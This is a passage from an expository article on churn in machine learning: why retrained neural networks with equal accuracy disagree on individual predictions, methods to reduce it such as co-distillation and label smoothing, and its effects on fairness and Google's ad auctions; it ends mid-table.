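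Some groups and classes varied more between runs than the overall results did. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the positive label was rare among men (0.8% of all training images were positive images of men), and the false negative rate for men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall false negative rate. Accuracy on portraits marked as old varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the least stable class varied 23 times as much as overall accuracy. Part of that difference comes from class size, since a class with a hundredth of the test images would vary about ten times as much even if every image were equally unstable. The rest suggests that some classes are harder to learn consistently.

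### The price of exact repetition

The slowdown from removing rounding noise depends heavily on the network and the chip. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on a V100, MobileNet, a small network built for phones, took about 1% more GPU time in deterministic mode, while the older VGG-19 took 85% more. Deterministic mode made a test network with large filters take seven and a half times as long on a P100, an older chip, but about twice as long on a T4.

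Engineers have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic training but not eliminated it. According to *DASH* (2026), companies that train large language models increasingly make their training deterministic as standard practice, although this can lower the throughput of the network's attention step by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling makes the deterministic backward pass of that step up to 1.28 times as fast. PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes. Guaranteeing repeatability across machines reduces performance more. Donaghy and colleagues achieved it across different chips, but used their hardware about a tenth as efficiently as the best non-repeatable software would have.

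Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained networks without a random seed. The initial weights come from fixed mathematical patterns such as cosine waves, and a formula based on the golden ratio sets the batch order. Repeated runs on the same hardware produced identical weights. On seven collections of medical images, with 20 runs per condition, the patterned initial weights performed as well as random ones.

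This guarantees zero churn between reruns. But the resulting network is one of many that the data would support, and a team that sees only that network can't tell which of its labels would change if training started from a different point.

### A condition for two labels to differ

Since eliminating randomness takes a lot of computation and only helps with exact reruns, Bhojanapalli and colleagues looked for training methods that make networks agree despite it. They started from the bound described earlier, under which two networks' labels can differ only if the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to more than the smaller of their margins. A network's margin is the gap between its top two probabilities.

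Suppose the first network gives a photograph 60% for cat, 30% for fox and 10% for dog, so its margin is 0.30. For a second network to answer "fox", it must give fox a higher probability than cat. Its probability for cat must therefore be lower than the first network's and its probability for fox higher, and those two changes together must exceed 0.30. Both are part of the summed difference between the networks' probabilities, so that must exceed 0.30 as well. The same argument works starting from the second network.

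In fact the argument gives more than the published bound. Suppose the second network gives cat 40%, fox 50% and dog 10%, a margin of 0.10. The two changes have to use up the first network's lead for cat and then create the second network's lead for fox, which takes 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The summed difference here is exactly 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. In general:

labels differ only if the summed difference ≥ margin₁ + margin₂

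When there are only two labels, the two sides are equal whenever the networks disagree.

The bound suggests that a team can reduce churn by training networks to have wider margins or to give more similar probabilities.

### Penalizing uncertainty

The first remedy adds a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels:

entropy = −(the sum over labels of p × ln p)

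With two labels, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% have 0.33. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained on the mixture

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × entropy

with α between 0.05 and 0.5. On ImageNet they applied the penalty only to the ten most probable labels. The entropy term does not involve the true label, so it also makes the network more certain of its wrong answers.

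The benefit was small. Churn fell from 15.2% to 14.9% on ImageNet, from 5.7% to 5.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 26.8% to 26.6% on CIFAR-100. The largest drop was on iNaturalist, from 27.0% to 25.8%, where accuracy also rose by 1.8 points. The team reported each method at the setting that gave the least churn, which exaggerates gains of a few tenths of a point.

The stronger form of the bound shows why the penalty does so little. Pushing both networks' probabilities toward 0 and 1 widens their margins, but where the networks disagree, it also widens the difference between their probabilities. Nothing in the penalty moves the two networks' decision boundaries closer together.

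The penalty also worsens calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the network's confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. The error rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points on ImageNet and from 15.2 to 17.4 on CIFAR-100. A variant of the penalty that rewards distance from an even spread of probabilities raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 21.8. This matters for a team that uses the probabilities as well as the labels, because the penalty reduces churn only very slightly.

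### Training two networks together

The second remedy, co-distillation, acts on the difference between networks directly. The team trains two networks side by side with different initial weights and minimizes

loss = cross-entropy₁ + cross-entropy₂ + β × symmetric KL between the two predictions

At the end they keep one network and discard the other. Symmetric KL can replace the summed difference in the bound because, by Pinsker's inequality, the summed difference is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. A KL of 0.005 therefore means the difference is at most 0.1. The team also tried penalizing the summed difference directly, but KL gave less churn and better accuracy.

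Anil and colleagues introduced co-distillation in 2018, mainly to speed up training on many machines. Each network learned to match the predictions of an older saved copy of the other, using an ordinary cross-entropy penalty that switched on abruptly after an initial period. Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead updated both networks together on their current predictions and raised the penalty gradually from the start. A strong early penalty harms accuracy because it trains each network to match the poor predictions of an untrained one, but if the penalty starts late, the networks have already diverged.

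Their results on ImageNet were as follows. Training cost is relative to one ordinary run.

| Method | Training cost | Accuracy | Churn | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.0% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 76.4% | 14.9% | 6.2 |
| Distillation from an ensemble of two | 3× | 75.8% | 12.9% | 2.1 |
| Co-distillation, 2018 version | 2× | 76.1% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
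| Co-distillation, symmetric KL | 2× | 76.7% | 11.5% | 2.4 |
| Symmetric KL and entropy penalty | 2× | 76.6% | 11.1% | 3.9 |

Symmetric KL reduced churn by a quarter and improved both accuracy and calibration. Its advantage over the 2018 version is mostly in calibration, since the two have almost the same churn. On the other datasets it cut churn by 25% (CIFAR-10), 34% (CIFAR-100), 19% (iNaturalist) and 41% (SVHN), and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points.

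An ensemble of two ordinary networks had about the same churn as co-distillation, 11.1%, and higher accuracy, 77.2%. The two methods take the same compute to train, but the ensemble requires running two networks for every prediction. Co-distillation is therefore most attractive for systems that make a great many predictions.

The table reports churn between single networks from separate pairs, which were trained independently. The bound covers only the two networks within a pair, so it can't fully explain the result. A more likely explanation is that each network learns from a partner with different random variation in its training, so the pair ends up close to the average of two runs, which varies less than a single run. The two-network ensemble has similar churn, which is consistent with this explanation.

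About 70% of the reduction in churn came from ImageNet photographs that both networks misclassified, but with different labels. The share of these photographs fell from about 6.3% to 3.6%, while the share that one network got right and the other got wrong fell from about 4.5% to 3.9%. An operator who cares mainly about losing right answers would therefore gain less than the total reduction suggests.

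Ordinary training settings can affect churn as much as methods designed to reduce it. Weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, lowered churn on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 5.7% and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 94.0%. Adding co-distillation lowered churn by only another 1.4 percentage points.

### Smoothing labels with neighbours

Bahri and Jiang changed the training labels instead. They started from label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one, such as 91% for the true class and 1% for each of nine others. Ordinary label smoothing treats every example alike, but their version smooths each label according to the labels of similar examples.

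It works in four steps. The team first trains a preliminary network in the usual way. They then run every training example through it and record the raw scores it gives to each label. For each example, they find the k training examples with the closest scores and average the labels of those neighbours. Finally they train a new network on the mixture

new label = (1 − a) × true label + a × [b × even spread + (1 − b) × neighbours' average]

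Suppose a handwritten 3 has seven 3s and three 8s as its ten nearest neighbours, and a and b are both 0.5. The even spread gives each digit 10%, so the new label is 70% for "3", 10% for "8" and 2.5% for each of the other digits. A mislabelled example, or one that sits between two classes, no longer pushes the network strongly toward a single class. Bahri and Jiang proved that with a suitable k the neighbours' average approaches the true probability of each label as fast as any method can.

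They compared this with other techniques on five image tasks and one task of detecting phishing websites, using small networks and five runs per setting. One of the other techniques, mixup, trains on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportion. The table gives churn in percent and, for co-distillation, shows the better of two versions.

| Task | Ordinary training | Ordinary smoothing | Co-distillation | Mixup | Neighbour smoothing | Ensemble of five |
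|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 9.1 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Portraits: smiling | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Portraits: high cheekbones | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Phishing | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Neighbour smoothing had the least churn of any single-network method on four tasks, and mixup had the least on the other two. Neighbour smoothing also matched or improved on the accuracy of ordinary training, with gains of up to 2.3 points. Its margin over mixup is within the run-to-run variation on several tasks, and mixup doesn't need a preliminary network. An ensemble of five networks had the least churn of all, but it takes five times as much compute to train and run.

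The best settings make the network's probabilities hard to use. On SVHN, a was 1 and b was 0.9, so the new labels didn't use the true label, and 90% of each one was spread evenly across the ten digits. Even when all the neighbours agreed on the right digit, it got 19% and each of the others got 9%. A network that learned these labels perfectly would usually pick the right digit but give it a probability of 19%.

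On SVHN with a at 0.005, the training labels are almost exactly the true ones, so the network should behave like an ordinarily trained one. Instead, its accuracy was about 74%, against 87% for ordinary training, and its churn was 28%. Bahri and Jiang don't explain this discrepancy, and it makes the SVHN comparison less trustworthy.

The two teams' results for co-distillation also differ. Both trained LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s, on SVHN, and both got about 14% churn with ordinary training. With the 2018 form of the penalty, Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn to 9.4%, but Bahri and Jiang reduced it only to 12.5%. The teams used different training algorithms and chose their settings differently. Bahri and Jiang put accuracy first and used churn only to break near-ties. A published reduction in churn is therefore only a rough guide to what another team would get.

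### Averaging within a single run

Snapshot ensembles provide some of the benefit of an ordinary ensemble without extra training. The training program lowers the step size to zero and raises it again several times in one run, saving a copy of the network each time the step size reaches zero. Summers and Dinneen found that an ensemble of five such copies reduced churn on CIFAR-10 from 10.7% to 6.1%. Ensembles of two and five independently trained networks reduced it to 6.9% and 4.1%, respectively.

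Averaging one network's predictions over altered versions of the same photograph also reduced churn. Churn fell to 8.2% with the photograph and its mirror image, and to 6.9% when 81 slightly different crops were added. Combining the crops and mirror images with the snapshots lowered it to 4.6%.

The same combination worked on ImageNet, where it cut churn between copies of a smaller network with 71.9% accuracy from 20.7% to 13.1%. The standard deviation of accuracy stayed at about 0.1 points, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement. All these methods add computation at prediction time, which hardly matters for a model that labels a few thousand images a day but can rule them out for a large online service.

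### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Most of these experiments started from random weights, but engineers now often take a network already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data. All the copies then share nearly all their initial weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment suggests that this should reduce churn, while Summers and Dinneen's suggests that any remaining randomness could be enough to restore it.

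Indirect evidence since 2025 suggests that shared pretraining makes retrained networks more similar, but that changing the fine-tuning seed still produces real differences. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared the visual concepts inside networks fine-tuned to recognize birds. Two networks with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for two with different pretraining.

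Overall scores often vary very little between fine-tuning runs. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained chest X-ray networks with three new seeds each and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The standard deviation was 0.001 or less for two of the networks, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. The fourth network scored 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 with the new ones, a gap large enough to change its rank in a comparison. These scores don't measure how often copies of the same network disagreed about individual X-rays.

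*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found much less consistency at the level of individual images. It fine-tuned classifiers ten times on retinal scans and bird photographs and measured how readily each network forgot each training image. Between seeds, the correlation of these measurements ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that every run forgot the same images to the same degree. An earlier version had reported correlations near zero because it matched images by their row number in each run. Different runs used different subsets in a different order, so it was mostly comparing unrelated images. Matching by file name fixed the error. The same mistake in a churn measurement would make two nearly identical networks appear to disagree on almost everything.

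## Why equally accurate models disagree

When Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network, any two copies gave different labels to about 570 of the 10,000 test photographs. Yet the number of photographs each copy labeled correctly had a standard deviation of only about 11. A theory of churn has to explain both why so many labels change and why the changes nearly cancel out in the number of correct labels.

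### When churn equals error

Suppose a team trains a network many times from one recipe, and a share q_k of the runs gives a certain photograph the label k. Two independent runs both choose k with probability q_k², so

churn on one photograph = 1 − (the sum over labels of q_k²)

If 70% of runs predict "cat" and 30% predict "fox", churn is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 42%. With two labels, churn equals the flip rate, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of runs that predict one of the labels.

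The true label does not appear in this formula, so churn and error need not be related. They are equal if the vote shares are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the photographs that 70% of runs call cats really are cats. Among 100 such photographs, 70 are cats and 30 are foxes. On the cats, 30% of runs are wrong, and on the foxes, 70% are wrong. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, the same as the churn. This is because the true label in effect behaves like the prediction of one more run.

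This is only true on average. Churn is 42% on each of those photographs, but the error rate is 30% on the cats and 70% on the foxes.

The following proof works for any number of labels. For each pairing of a photograph with a possible label, let q be the share of runs that choose that label. The chance that two runs agree on a photograph is the sum of q² over its pairings, and the chance that a run is right is the q of the correct pairing. Suppose that, among all pairings with the same q, a fraction q are correct. Those pairings then add an average of q² each to the accuracy, which is also what they add to the agreement. Accuracy therefore equals agreement, and error equals churn. The condition applies to all labels pooled together, so too many votes for "cat" can make up for too few for "fox".

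Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved this result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* and tested it on residual, convolutional and fully connected networks, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size. They wanted to estimate a network's error without labelled test data. Earlier work had found that churn and error were nearly equal for networks trained on separate data. The team expected much less churn when both networks saw the same examples, but the drop was small. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training photographs, copies that differed only in their initial weights had 33.7% error and 30.7% churn, while copies trained on different photographs had 34.1% error and 35.4% churn.

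Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between churn and error can't exceed the calibration error of the vote shares. To compute the calibration error, they take the gap between each vote share q and the fraction of pairings at that q that are correct, weight it by the number of such pairings per photograph, and sum over all values of q. For the copies with different initial weights, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0. They left open why the vote shares of neural networks should be calibrated.

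Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the method is circular. A team can't know that churn equals error on new data without checking that the vote shares are calibrated on that data, and this check requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their paper as a caveat.

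The objection would matter less if calibration carried over from one data set to another, so Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted the test photographs by how much the networks disagreed and measured calibration as they added photographs with more disagreement. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, which is when an operator would most want a warning, and worse again on CINIC-10, which adds photographs from another source. But the gap between error and churn levelled off even as calibration worsened, and Kirsch and Gal say the calibration measures don't explain this. Their objection means that churn can't replace labels on unfamiliar data, but the identity can still explain churn on data that already has labels.

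### Testing the identity on published results

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results allow a test on five collections of photographs. An exact count shows what to look for. Two copies can give the same wrong label, which adds to the error but not to the churn. They can also split, with the first right and the second wrong, which adds to the churn but not to the first copy's error. All other errors of the first copy count toward both. So, without any assumption,

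error − churn = (same wrong label) − (first copy right, second wrong)

The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and churn rates. All figures are percentages of the test photographs.

| Collection | Error | Churn | Same wrong label | First right, second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| SVHN | 12.8 | 14.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
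| ImageNet | 24.0 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| iNaturalist | 39.0 | 27.0 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

The identity is almost exact on the two CIFAR collections and roughly right on SVHN. It fails badly on ImageNet and iNaturalist, where copies agree with each other much more often than they are correct. On ImageNet, two copies agree on 84.8% of photographs, but each is right on only 76.0%. By Jiang and colleagues' bound, the calibration error of the vote shares must be at least 8.8 points on ImageNet and 12.0 on iNaturalist. Using churn to estimate the ImageNet network's error rate would give 15%, when the actual rate was 24%.

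The individual ImageNet networks were better calibrated than the CIFAR-100 networks, for which the identity holds, with an expected calibration error of 3.7 points against 15.2. Each network's probabilities can be calibrated even when the votes across runs are not. Suppose every run gives each of 100 photographs a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a fox, and 60 of them are cats. Each network's probabilities are calibrated, but every run answers "cat" for all 100 photographs, so churn is zero and the error rate is 40%.

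The ImageNet networks' probabilities probably reflect much of their uncertainty, so the runs tend to choose the same label. Each CIFAR-100 network is overconfident, but different runs are overconfident about different labels, so their uncertainty appears as disagreement between runs. Photographs with a wrong or debatable official label could also contribute, since every run might predict the same other label. The published figures can't separate these causes.

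Co-distillation, which trains two networks together with a penalty for disagreeing, gives some support to this explanation. On CIFAR-100 it cut the error rate from 26.7% to 23.4% and churn from 26.8% to 17.7%, so the identity between error and churn no longer held. The calibration error of the single networks fell from 15.2 to 11.4 points. The networks' remaining mistakes also became more alike, as the share of photographs to which two separately trained copies gave the same wrong label rose from 8.4% to 12.7%.

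### Why accuracy barely changes

When a network is retrained, the labels it newly gets right and newly gets wrong largely cancel out, because its mistakes on different inputs are nearly independent. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Of the resulting networks, 36.2% labelled one test photograph correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did.

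The identity then predicts how much accuracy should vary. If a share q of runs gives one of two labels to an input, the variance of a single run's result on it is q(1 − q), which is half the flip rate. When results on n inputs are independent, the variance of the accuracy is therefore the churn divided by 2n. Calibration makes churn equal to error, so

variance of test accuracy ≈ error ÷ 2n

With 10% error and 10,000 test inputs, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. The usual textbook formula for the variance, error × (1 − error) ÷ n, gives a standard deviation of 0.30 points because it treats every input as equally likely to be misclassified. Jordan compared the two formulas on 511 two-label tasks built from CIFAR-10, and the calibration formula's mean squared error against the observed variances was about 70 times smaller. For tasks with more than two labels, Jordan proved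 only a lower limit on the variance, the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of labels.

A random seed that produces high accuracy on one test set has little advantage on other, similar data. After full training, Jordan's networks averaged 94.4% accuracy, and a few exceeded 95%. Jordan split the test photographs into two halves and picked the best quarter of runs on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across runs, compared with the 0.15 observed on the test set. A team that retrains until it gets a high score therefore gains almost nothing in quality, but changes which inputs the network gets wrong.

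Retrained models aren't always equally accurate, though. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, a thousand times each to recognize paraphrases. The larger model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, nearly all of it (2.08) from real differences in quality. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Real differences also appeared when the test photographs came from a different source than the training photographs. In such cases, two retrained models may disagree because one is worse.

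### The set of near-equally good models

Random seeds produce only some of the models that an operator could reasonably have chosen. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model of a given type that is almost as good as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models whose loss is at most the baseline's loss + ε

The baseline is the model with the lowest loss, such as error rate, on the training data. Another model counts as good enough if its loss is within ε of the baseline's, where ε is a tolerance that the analyst picks. In practice nobody can list every neural network that qualifies, so analysts train many copies with different seeds and keep those within the tolerance. Predictive multiplicity means that these models make conflicting predictions for the same input.

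Watson-Daniels and colleagues proved several results about churn in such a set. The simplest follows from the rule that churn can't exceed the sum of two error rates:

churn between the baseline and any model in the set ≤ 2 × baseline error + ε

With a baseline error of 10% and a tolerance of 1 point, churn could reach 21%.

They also showed that swapping the current model for another one drawn from the same random training procedure doesn't change the expected churn against a future model, because the two are interchangeable until someone examines their predictions. Once trained, some copies are better starting points than others. A copy that gives the label most runs give on nearly every input will disagree less with future runs than one with many unusual answers, and a team can identify it by training several copies and comparing their predictions.

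Their third result covers an update to the training data. It assumes a β-stable training method, in which replacing one training example changes no prediction score by more than β. It also measures "smooth" churn, which gives partial weight to predictions within a distance γ of the threshold. For n training examples,

expected smooth churn ≤ β√(πn) ÷ γ + 2ε

This bound is hard to apply to neural networks. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, its first term stays below 10% only if β is under 0.00006. A tiny change to one initial weight can change many of a network's predictions, so there is little reason to expect that much stability. The 2ε term also looks too small as a limit on changed labels, because it compares models by their average loss, in which wins and negative flips cancel. By the simpler bound, two models with the same loss can disagree on a share of examples up to twice their error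 rate.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained small networks on census, credit and mortgage records. In each dataset, near-equally good models gave conflicting labels to between 2.1% and 5.3% of the test cases. The researchers then simulated updates by adding training data. Going from 95% of the data to all of it changed 0.7% to 2.9% of labels, and going from half to all changed 4.2% to 5.8%. After the smaller update, 73% to 85% of the changed cases were among those already in conflict, compared with 47% to 68% after the larger one. A random list of the same size would have included only 2% to 5% of the changed cases. Conflict between models therefore helps identify which labels will change, but it misses many of them when the data changes a lot. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* accordingly treats conflict between models and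 changes after an update as distinct kinds of arbitrariness.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also trained networks designed to be less certain about inputs unlike the training data. These uncertainty-aware networks gave conflicting predictions for 10% to 14% of cases, roughly two to seven times the rate for ordinary networks on the same records. The uncertainty-aware networks' estimates of their own uncertainty identified the unstable cases fairly well, but only for networks of the same kind.

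### Is an arbitrary answer unfair?

If models with nearly equal accuracy disagree about a loan applicant, the outcome depends on which one the lender happened to train. Kulynych and colleagues argue that this makes the decision hard to justify, since the lender can't defend a refusal by citing accuracy when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. They also found that disagreement can be more common in some demographic groups than in others.

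One could argue that the disagreement is harmless because it occurs in uncertain cases. If an applicant has an even chance of repaying, neither decision is a mistake, and no model could have done better. The identity partly supports this argument, because when the vote shares are calibrated, cases that split the runs evenly have evenly mixed outcomes.

But that is a fact about groups. In a group where half of the applicants would repay, more data or a better model might identify which ones. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty in the outcome itself from uncertainty due to limited knowledge, and Kirsch and Gal point out that the disagreement rate in the identity mixes the two. Two networks that both predict 0.5 have the same average prediction as two that predict 0.1 and 0.9, but only the second pair shows that training has not settled the probability.

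Kulynych and colleagues' work on privacy shows that training can introduce disagreement between models that would otherwise agree. Ordinary logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, has no churn when retrained on the same data. One way to protect privacy is to add random noise to its weights. If a case is one standard deviation of that noise away from the decision boundary, 16% of the noisy models classify it differently from the original model, and two noisy models disagree on it 27% of the time. Doubling the noise raises these figures to 31% and 43%. With other privacy methods, even confident predictions can become unstable.

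The reply therefore works best when an operator has checked that a case is still uncertain after averaging many runs. Multiplicity can also help applicants. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, note that an operator can pick the fairest of several equally accurate models, and that some legal scholars think companies should have a duty to look for the least discriminatory one.

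### Using a disagreement to find an error

When two models give the same person different probabilities, at least one must be wrong, even though nobody can observe that person's true probability. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein turned this into a procedure called Reconcile, which Behzad and colleagues implemented and tested. It works on models that predict a yes-or-no outcome:

1. Find the inputs on which the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount ε.
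2. Separate those where the first model's prediction is higher from those where it is lower, and take a group on which the models' errors are large enough to correct.
3. Compare each model's average prediction in the group with the actual rate of positive outcomes.
4. Shift the predictions of the model that is further off, for that group only, to match the actual rate.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of inputs.

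Suppose one model predicts an average default rate of 30% for 1,000 loan applicants, another predicts 20%, and 22% actually default. Lowering each of the first model's predictions by 8 points, so that they average 22%, reduces its average squared error on those applicants by 0.08² = 0.0064 and shrinks the gap between the models' average predictions from 10 points to 2.

If the models differ by more than ε on a share α of inputs, then either the inputs where the first model predicts higher or those where the second does make up at least α/2 of all inputs. In that group, at least one model's average prediction is off from the average outcome by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model lowers its overall squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. The published theorem guarantees half that reduction. Since squared error can't go below zero, the procedure has to stop.

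Behzad and colleagues ran the procedure on five datasets about people, including criminal justice, income and credit data, using pairs of similarly accurate models built in four ways. The procedure converged quickly, and the models in each pair ended up making almost identical predictions.

The guarantee depends on labelled data from the population that the models will serve, with enough examples in each group to estimate its true rate. It also covers only the original two models, so a lender that trains another pair next year may get different predictions. Churn can still occur at a decision threshold, because two predictions within ε of each other can fall on opposite sides of it.

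### How accuracy can limit disagreement

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* covers models trained separately on independent samples, with no coordination. Its starting point is the formula that Krogh and Vedelsby used for ensembles, applied to two models and rearranged:

average squared gap between two models = 2 × (error₁ + error₂ − 2 × error of their average)

Here error means average squared error. In the earlier example, with a true value of 5 and predictions of 4 and 8, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 − 2) = 16, which is the squared gap between 4 and 8.

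If two models disagree a lot, averaging them would reduce the error a lot. So if no model of the same kind could do much better than these two, they must nearly agree. This holds even if nobody builds the average and both models are inaccurate.

The paper applies this to four training methods. One is stacking, which trains k models and fits a linear combination of their predictions. The average of two such combinations is itself a combination of 2k models, so

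expected squared gap ≤ 4 × (error with k models − error with 2k models)

If stacking 10 models gives an error of 0.100 and stacking 20 gives 0.098, the average squared gap between predictions is at most 0.008, which is four times the drop in error. That corresponds to a typical difference of at most about 0.09. A team can therefore keep doubling the number of stacked models, k, until the error stops falling, and the models will then also be stable. The factor of 4 can't be reduced in general, because the paper constructs cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

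Under this limit, a gain of only 0.002 from doubling the number of models still allows differences of 9 percentage points if the predictions are probabilities, enough to change many labels near a threshold. The error curve must flatten somewhere, but under the paper's guarantee, reaching a doubling that gains no more than 0.01 could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ models in the worst case. Using the result in practice therefore means measuring the curve on held-out data.

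The average of two neural networks of size n is a network of size 2n. If doubling the size would hardly lower the error, the two smaller networks must give similar predictions, however different their weights are. This argument assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size, including the best arrangement of connections. Ordinary training fixes the arrangement in advance and is not guaranteed to find nearly the best network, so two real networks can disagree more than the bound allows.

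## Ad click and recommendation models at Google

In online advertising, disagreement between retrained models matters even when no predicted label changes, because the predicted click probabilities help decide which ads appear and what advertisers pay. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind Google's search ads. It has billions of weights, trains on more than 100 billion examples and answers well over 100,000 requests per second.

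### From a click prediction to an auction

When someone types a query, the network estimates the probability of a click for each eligible ad. Advertisers pay per click, so a simple auction multiplies this probability by the advertiser's bid to get the expected value of showing the ad once. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues use the query "yarn for sale", for which the model might predict a click rate of 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. Suppose the shops bid $1.00 and $1.50, and a second copy of the model gives slightly different predictions:

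| | Bid | First copy's prediction | Value per showing | Second copy's prediction | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | $1.00 | 15.3% | 15.3 cents | 16.0% | 16.0 cents |
| Shop 2 | $1.50 | 10.4% | 15.6 cents | 10.0% | 15.0 cents |

Shop 2 wins the top place with the first copy and shop 1 wins it with the second, although both predictions moved by less than 5%. The price also changes. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept it on top, shop 2 pays $1.47 per click with the first copy (15.3 ÷ 0.104), and shop 1 pays $0.94 with the second (15.0 ÷ 0.160). Google's real auction also determines where each ad goes and how it looks, but it relies on the same predictions.

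Google often shows no ads, so the system also has to compare each ad with showing nothing. A copy of the model whose predictions were all 10% higher would rank the ads in the same order but show more of them. The engineers therefore need good calibration for each ad as well as a good ranking.

Copies of a model can disagree on individual ads even when their average losses are the same. Suppose the true click rate is 2% for every ad. One copy predicts 1.8% for half of the ads and 2.2% for the other half, and another copy does the reverse. Their average losses are identical, and only about 0.1% above the loss of a perfect model. The relative PD between them, the gap between two predictions divided by their average, is 20%.

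### How copies drift apart

The search ads model trains continuously. It goes through the log of past ads once, roughly in the order users saw them, and continues as new examples arrive. The log contains only ads that some model selected. The yarn query would mostly produce data about shop 2's ad in the top place if the first copy were in service, and about shop 1's if the second were. Each copy would then learn from the results of its own rankings, and the gap between them could grow.

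Users can notice the result. Shamir and Lin describe someone who searches for jobs, sees two attractive ones, opens one and plans to return to the other. When the person repeats the search later, the second job no longer appears. This can happen even if the job market hasn't changed, because different copies of a model may answer the two requests, or the operator may have refreshed the model in between.

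Engineers first screen a new design on logged data, then test it in a live trial, and then retrain it for launch. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues warn that a gain seen in the trial can disappear after retraining. The trial measures one trained copy of the model, and part of that copy's gain may come from how its predictions happened to change the auctions. Retraining produces another copy with the same average loss but different auction results. Since many dozens of engineers may be working on one model, a team that launches every design that did well in trials will launch some that were only lucky.

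Shared training data can bias a trial of a new model. In a typical trial, some users get the incumbent and others get the candidate, but both models train on the pooled logs. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives an example in which the candidate favours recently published content. Its users engage with more of that content, the incumbent trains on their clicks, and it starts to behave more like the candidate. The paper calls the resulting bias in the comparison "symbiosis bias". *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) makes the same objection to trials of models that train separately but use input features computed from pooled behaviour.

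Training each model only on its own users' data would remove the bias, but each would then have less data than it would after launch. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled data and weighting it. An extra model estimates how likely each example is to have come from the incumbent's or the candidate's users, and the incumbent and candidate each give more weight to examples typical of their own users. Neither method addresses random variation between training runs.

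Live trials are expensive, so Google's engineers use prediction difference (PD) as an early check. They train two copies of a proposed design, compare their predictions on the same examples, and can drop an unstable design before it reaches users. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues found that lowering PD was enough to make the important system measurements more repeatable.

### The differences Google measured

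Both Google teams saw relative PDs between copies of deep models that reached 20% or more. Fixing the initial weights, applying dropout and augmenting the data either failed to reduce PD or reduced accuracy. The table gives the PD for each design the teams compared. SmeLU, a smooth activation function, and anti-distillation, a way of training ensembles, are explained below.

| Source | One ordinary network | Ensemble of three | Ensemble with anti-distillation | One network with SmeLU |
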